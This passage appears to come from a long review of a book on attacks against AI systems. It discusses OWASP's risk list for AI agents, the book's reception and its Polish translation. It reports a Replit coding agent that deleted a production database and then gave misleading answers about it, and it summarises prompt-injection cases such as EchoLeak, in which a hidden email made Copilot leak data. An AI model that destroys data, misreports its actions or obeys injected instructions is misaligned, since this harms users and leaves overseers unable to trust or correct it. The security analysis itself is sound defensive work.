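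AI agents are a bigger challenge. An agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions, such as sending emails or changing files. None of the book's nineteen chapter titles mentions agents, and the chatbot in the case study only gives advice. OWASP's project had already warned about "excessive agency", but Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario explain in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project felt it needed to cover the risks in more depth once chatbots had turned into agents. The list came out in December 2025, with Sotiropoulos as chair.

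Some of its ten risks are attacks from the book, but with worse consequences. Goal hijacking is prompt injection against a system that can act. In the EchoLeak attack, an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot use the victim's permissions to send out private data. Supply chain attacks, unexpected code execution and the poisoning of an agent's memory also have precedents in the book.

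Other risks come from agents' permissions and from their dealings with each other and with people. Agents may misuse legitimate tools, inherit passwords or access rights they shouldn't have, accept forged messages from other agents, or persuade a person to approve something harmful. Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. In Sotiropoulos's example, a detection agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents then shut down the network. The example adds a sensible caution to his earlier advice to use AI for monitoring.

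The tenth risk on an OWASP security list is the rogue agent, which departs from its purpose. Sotiropoulos's example is a coding agent from the company Replit that, without being attacked, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The list now includes a failure that would have fallen at least partly under safety in chapter 17 of the book.

Two parts of the 2024 method are also harder to apply to agents. A team draws the trust boundary on a diagram of known components, but an agent may load new tools or start talking to other agents while it is running. MLSecOps also runs many of its checks before release, whereas developers increasingly adapt agents by giving them memory instead of retraining them. As Sotiropoulos points out, this moves the risks of fine-tuning out of the controlled training pipeline and into the running system. Checking the model file's hash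 won't detect false information in the agent's memory.

His newer advice addresses this with controls that work during operation: narrow permissions for each tool, approval for individual actions, credentials tied to a single task, checks on whatever enters memory, and limits on how far a failure can spread. If the supermarket let FoodieAI order groceries, the malicious review in the table could make it spend a customer's money, so the review's impact might rise from 4 to 5 and its score from 12 to 15. The threat model still works, but the team would want a spending limit that the model can't change and a confirmation screen that shows the actual order rather than the chatbot's description of it.

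## How have reviewers and practitioners received it?

Few people have reviewed the book publicly. One review appeared in the security press, five short ones are from Amazon customers, and a long one is from a Goodreads member who read the book in Polish. All seven reviewers like the book overall, but several warn that it is difficult, even though Sotiropoulos wrote it partly for people who know no machine learning.

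### A review for security leaders

Help Net Security, a news site for security professionals, calls the book "a serious reference for those charged with securing AI systems". The review had appeared by early December 2025. It probably wasn't written for the book's launch, because it lists Sotiropoulos as Head of AI Security at Kainos, a title he didn't yet hold when the book came out.

The reviewer writes mainly for chief information security officers. Many of them will never build a model, but they have to judge vendors' claims and understand the limits of what their own teams deploy. The reviewer thinks the opening chapters explain enough for that in plain language. For these readers, the attack exercises are useful mainly for showing how easily someone can introduce a weakness during a model's development.

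The reviewer finds the defensive material most useful to security leaders, because Sotiropoulos offers mitigations for each class of attack and then covers governance and testing across a company. The generative AI examples should also help them explain the risks to a board.

Of the seven reviews, this is the only one from a professional outlet, so I'd give it more weight than a customer's star rating. But it mostly summarizes the book's contents. The reviewer makes no criticisms and doesn't mention running any of the code, so an engineer can't use the review to judge whether the exercises work.

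### Ratings and reviews on Amazon

In March 2025, Packt's page for the book showed an average of 4.9 out of 5 from 13 Amazon ratings. The percentages on the page correspond to twelve five-star ratings and one four-star rating. The page showed the same average and number of ratings in January 2026, so either nobody had rated the book in the meantime or Packt had stopped updating the figures.

Thirteen ratings is very few, and one additional one-star rating would have lowered the average from 4.92 to 4.64. The people who rate a specialist book also tend to be those interested enough to buy it and read some of it. Packt encourages ratings by including a link to the Amazon review page in the book, which is common practice, but the readers who respond aren't a random sample.

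The five written reviews on Packt's page all give the book five stars and date from about the first three months after publication. The earliest, by T J Coup, appeared six days after publication and recommends the book to all IT professionals. O'Reilly estimates the reading time at sixteen and a half hours, so six days was enough to read the book, but probably not to do the exercises as well.

The most informative of the five reviews is by a customer named Andy, who likes the sample code and the logical layout. Andy particularly praises the architecture diagrams, which mark the part of a system that each attack targets. These are useful in a book with so many attacks, because a team can compare them with its own system to see where to look first. Andy also values the advice on protecting systems that are already running, since few companies can start from scratch.

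Andy's first reservation is that readers had "better have solid AI design and cybersecurity" in their recent past. His second is that the book is more like an encyclopedia for a company's AI teams than a book for one person. The second reservation seems fair to me, given how much the book covers. The person who fine-tunes a model, the person who runs the release pipeline and the head of security would each need different chapters, and few people do all three jobs.

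The other customers say less. Brandon Lachterman finds the book very technical but clear, and plans to keep it for reference. Matthew Kiely likes being able to set up a test environment and watch the attacks work, and adds that the book is "not for the faint hearted". Dwayne Natwick praises the explanations of how the attacks work and how to defend against them, but mentions having received a copy, presumably a free one. Review copies are common, but this review is weaker evidence than one from someone who bought the book.

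### A reader of the Polish edition

Goodreads lists three five-star ratings and one two-star rating. The average is 4.25, but four ratings are too few for it to mean much. The site's only written review, dated 8 September 2025, is more useful because it is the most critical and specific of the seven reviews. Nothing connects it with the two-star rating, and the reviewer concludes that the book is very valuable.

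The reviewer found the book off-putting at times but kept wanting to return to it. They complained that the introduction covers AI briefly and in slogans, as if for readers who already know the field. At times it reminded them of a friend showing off how many complex terms he knows.

The reviewer is much happier with the attacks. In their view, most books stop at threats that are easy to imagine, such as prompt injection or unbounded consumption (making a model do so much work that the service slows down or its owner gets a huge bill). Sotiropoulos also covers less familiar attacks, which often require advanced tools or higher mathematics. For each attack, the reviewer found a description, a list of its types, examples from industry, a way to reproduce it and a reference to the original research paper. They treat the book as a lexicon to return to when they want to use one of the techniques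 in a test.

The references are perhaps the most practical feature reviewers mention. In the preface, Sotiropoulos says that researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial AI, and that he will group them by theme and point readers to the details. A tester who needs more than the book's few pages on an attack can therefore go straight to the right paper.

The reviewer also complains mildly that some of the printed code samples make no sense without the full version in Packt's GitHub repository. They don't consider the code essential on a first reading, and they suggest treating the printed extracts as a commentary on the online files. That seems sensible, but it means keeping a computer at hand for the technical chapters.

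Some of the reviewer's other complaints apply only to the Polish edition, *Ataki na AI, środki neutralizujące i strategie obronne* (2025), which Zbigniew Waśko translated for the publisher Helion. The reviewer says that the translation at first gives the English originals beside the Polish technical terms but later uses the Polish terms alone, so the reviewer constantly had to work out which English term each one stood for.

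The opening pages bear out part of this. In the preface, Waśko does give English terms in brackets. But he calls the evasion attacks of chapter 7 "ataki unikania" there, while Helion's contents list has "ataki unikowe". The inference attacks of chapter 9 also have one Polish name in the preface and another in the contents list. A reader who is trying to match Polish terms with English ones therefore sometimes has two Polish terms to match. (Waśko leaves a few terms, such as "backdoor" and "clean-label", in English.)

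The preface also contains a more serious error. Sotiropoulos says in English that a basic understanding of security is "beneficial" to readers, but the Polish sentence presents it as something they will gain from the book. A buyer who relied on that sentence could start less prepared than he intended.

The reviewer's last complaint is that the illustrations, originally in colour, are much harder to read in greyscale. This is a fault of the printing, but it matters more here than in most security books because several of the exercises involve comparing pictures, and details such as a cyan square in the corner of an airplane photograph are much less obvious in grey.

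It is harder to tell whether the book or its translation is to blame for the complaint about the introduction. A clumsy translation can make a brisk explanation sound like a string of slogans, but it can't account for the brevity. In Helion's edition, chapter 1 has eleven pages, including the summary and the further reading. About one page covers the main machine learning algorithms, and about two cover neural networks and deep learning. Chapter 7, on evasion, has 33 pages. I think the brevity is a fault of the book itself, as are the incomplete code samples, and at least some of the awkwardness comes from the translation.

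### Can a newcomer to machine learning follow it?

In the preface, Sotiropoulos promises beginners that they will learn enough to understand, detect and defend against attacks. He opens chapter 1 by promising them a "firm grasp" of the critical concepts by the end of the chapter.

Andy and the Goodreads reviewer disagree with him. Both think the reader needs a solid background, and they seem to have reached this view independently, since one read the book in English and the other in Polish. Help Net Security's reviewer, who found the early explanations plain, judges them by a different standard. An executive needs to know what training is to question a vendor, but an engineer trying to reproduce a Carlini and Wagner attack also needs to know how an optimiser works.

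None of the seven reviewers claims to have been new to machine learning when they started, so none has reported as the kind of reader Sotiropoulos describes. The experienced reviewers may be overestimating how much a beginner needs. Chapter 2 also repeats the basics with working code, which could suit a programmer better than the definitions in chapter 1. Still, eleven pages is short for an introduction to machine learning, and Sotiropoulos warns in the preface that the book is "demanding at times". A newcomer would probably benefit from a separate introduction.

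Several reviewers praise the hands-on approach, but none describes completing an exercise or says that a team used the book to secure a real system.

### Endorsements, sales and university courses

Packt's description of the book opens with praise from Elaine Doyle, a vice-president and cybersecurity architect at Salesforce. She likes how Sotiropoulos explains the attacks, shows readers how to run them in their own test environment and then turns to defence. Her experience makes her opinion relevant, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so hers isn't evidence of how many other experts would agree.

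Three technical reviewers also read the book before publication, and the Polish edition gives their backgrounds. Ads Dawson worked on OWASP's project for language model applications, as did Sotiropoulos. Ron F. Del Rosario, a security architect at SAP, belonged to the same community and later worked with Sotiropoulos on the OWASP list for agents. Muhammed Erbas studies attacks on self-steering ships at Tallinn University of Technology and has spoken at OWASP events. All three were well placed to catch technical mistakes, but their job was to help improve the book, and they had some connection with Sotiropoulos's professional circle.

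OWASP's biography of Sotiropoulos calls him the "bestselling author" of the book but gives no sales figure, ranking or date, and no public figure seems to exist elsewhere. The word has no fixed meaning in publishing, and authors sometimes use it after a book has briefly led one of Amazon's narrow categories, which can take few sales. The claim is unconfirmed, though the small number of ratings doesn't disprove it, since companies may buy technical books for their staff and many people read them through subscriptions.

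The Polish translation is better evidence of commercial interest, because Helion had to pay for it and must have expected enough buyers. The English edition has attracted less attention in Poland, where the e-book shop Ebookpoint had no reader ratings for it in June 2026.

No university reading list that includes the book or academic work that cites it has come to light either, although a search can easily miss both. This may have more to do with how universities teach the subject than with the book's quality. Swarthmore College, an American liberal arts college, ran a course on AI security in autumn 2026 that had no required textbook and took all its main readings from research papers. In the second week, students read the 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the first technique Sotiropoulos demonstrates in chapter 7. A security engineer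 without a lecturer to guide them through a paper like that may be glad to have Sotiropoulos's explanation and code first.
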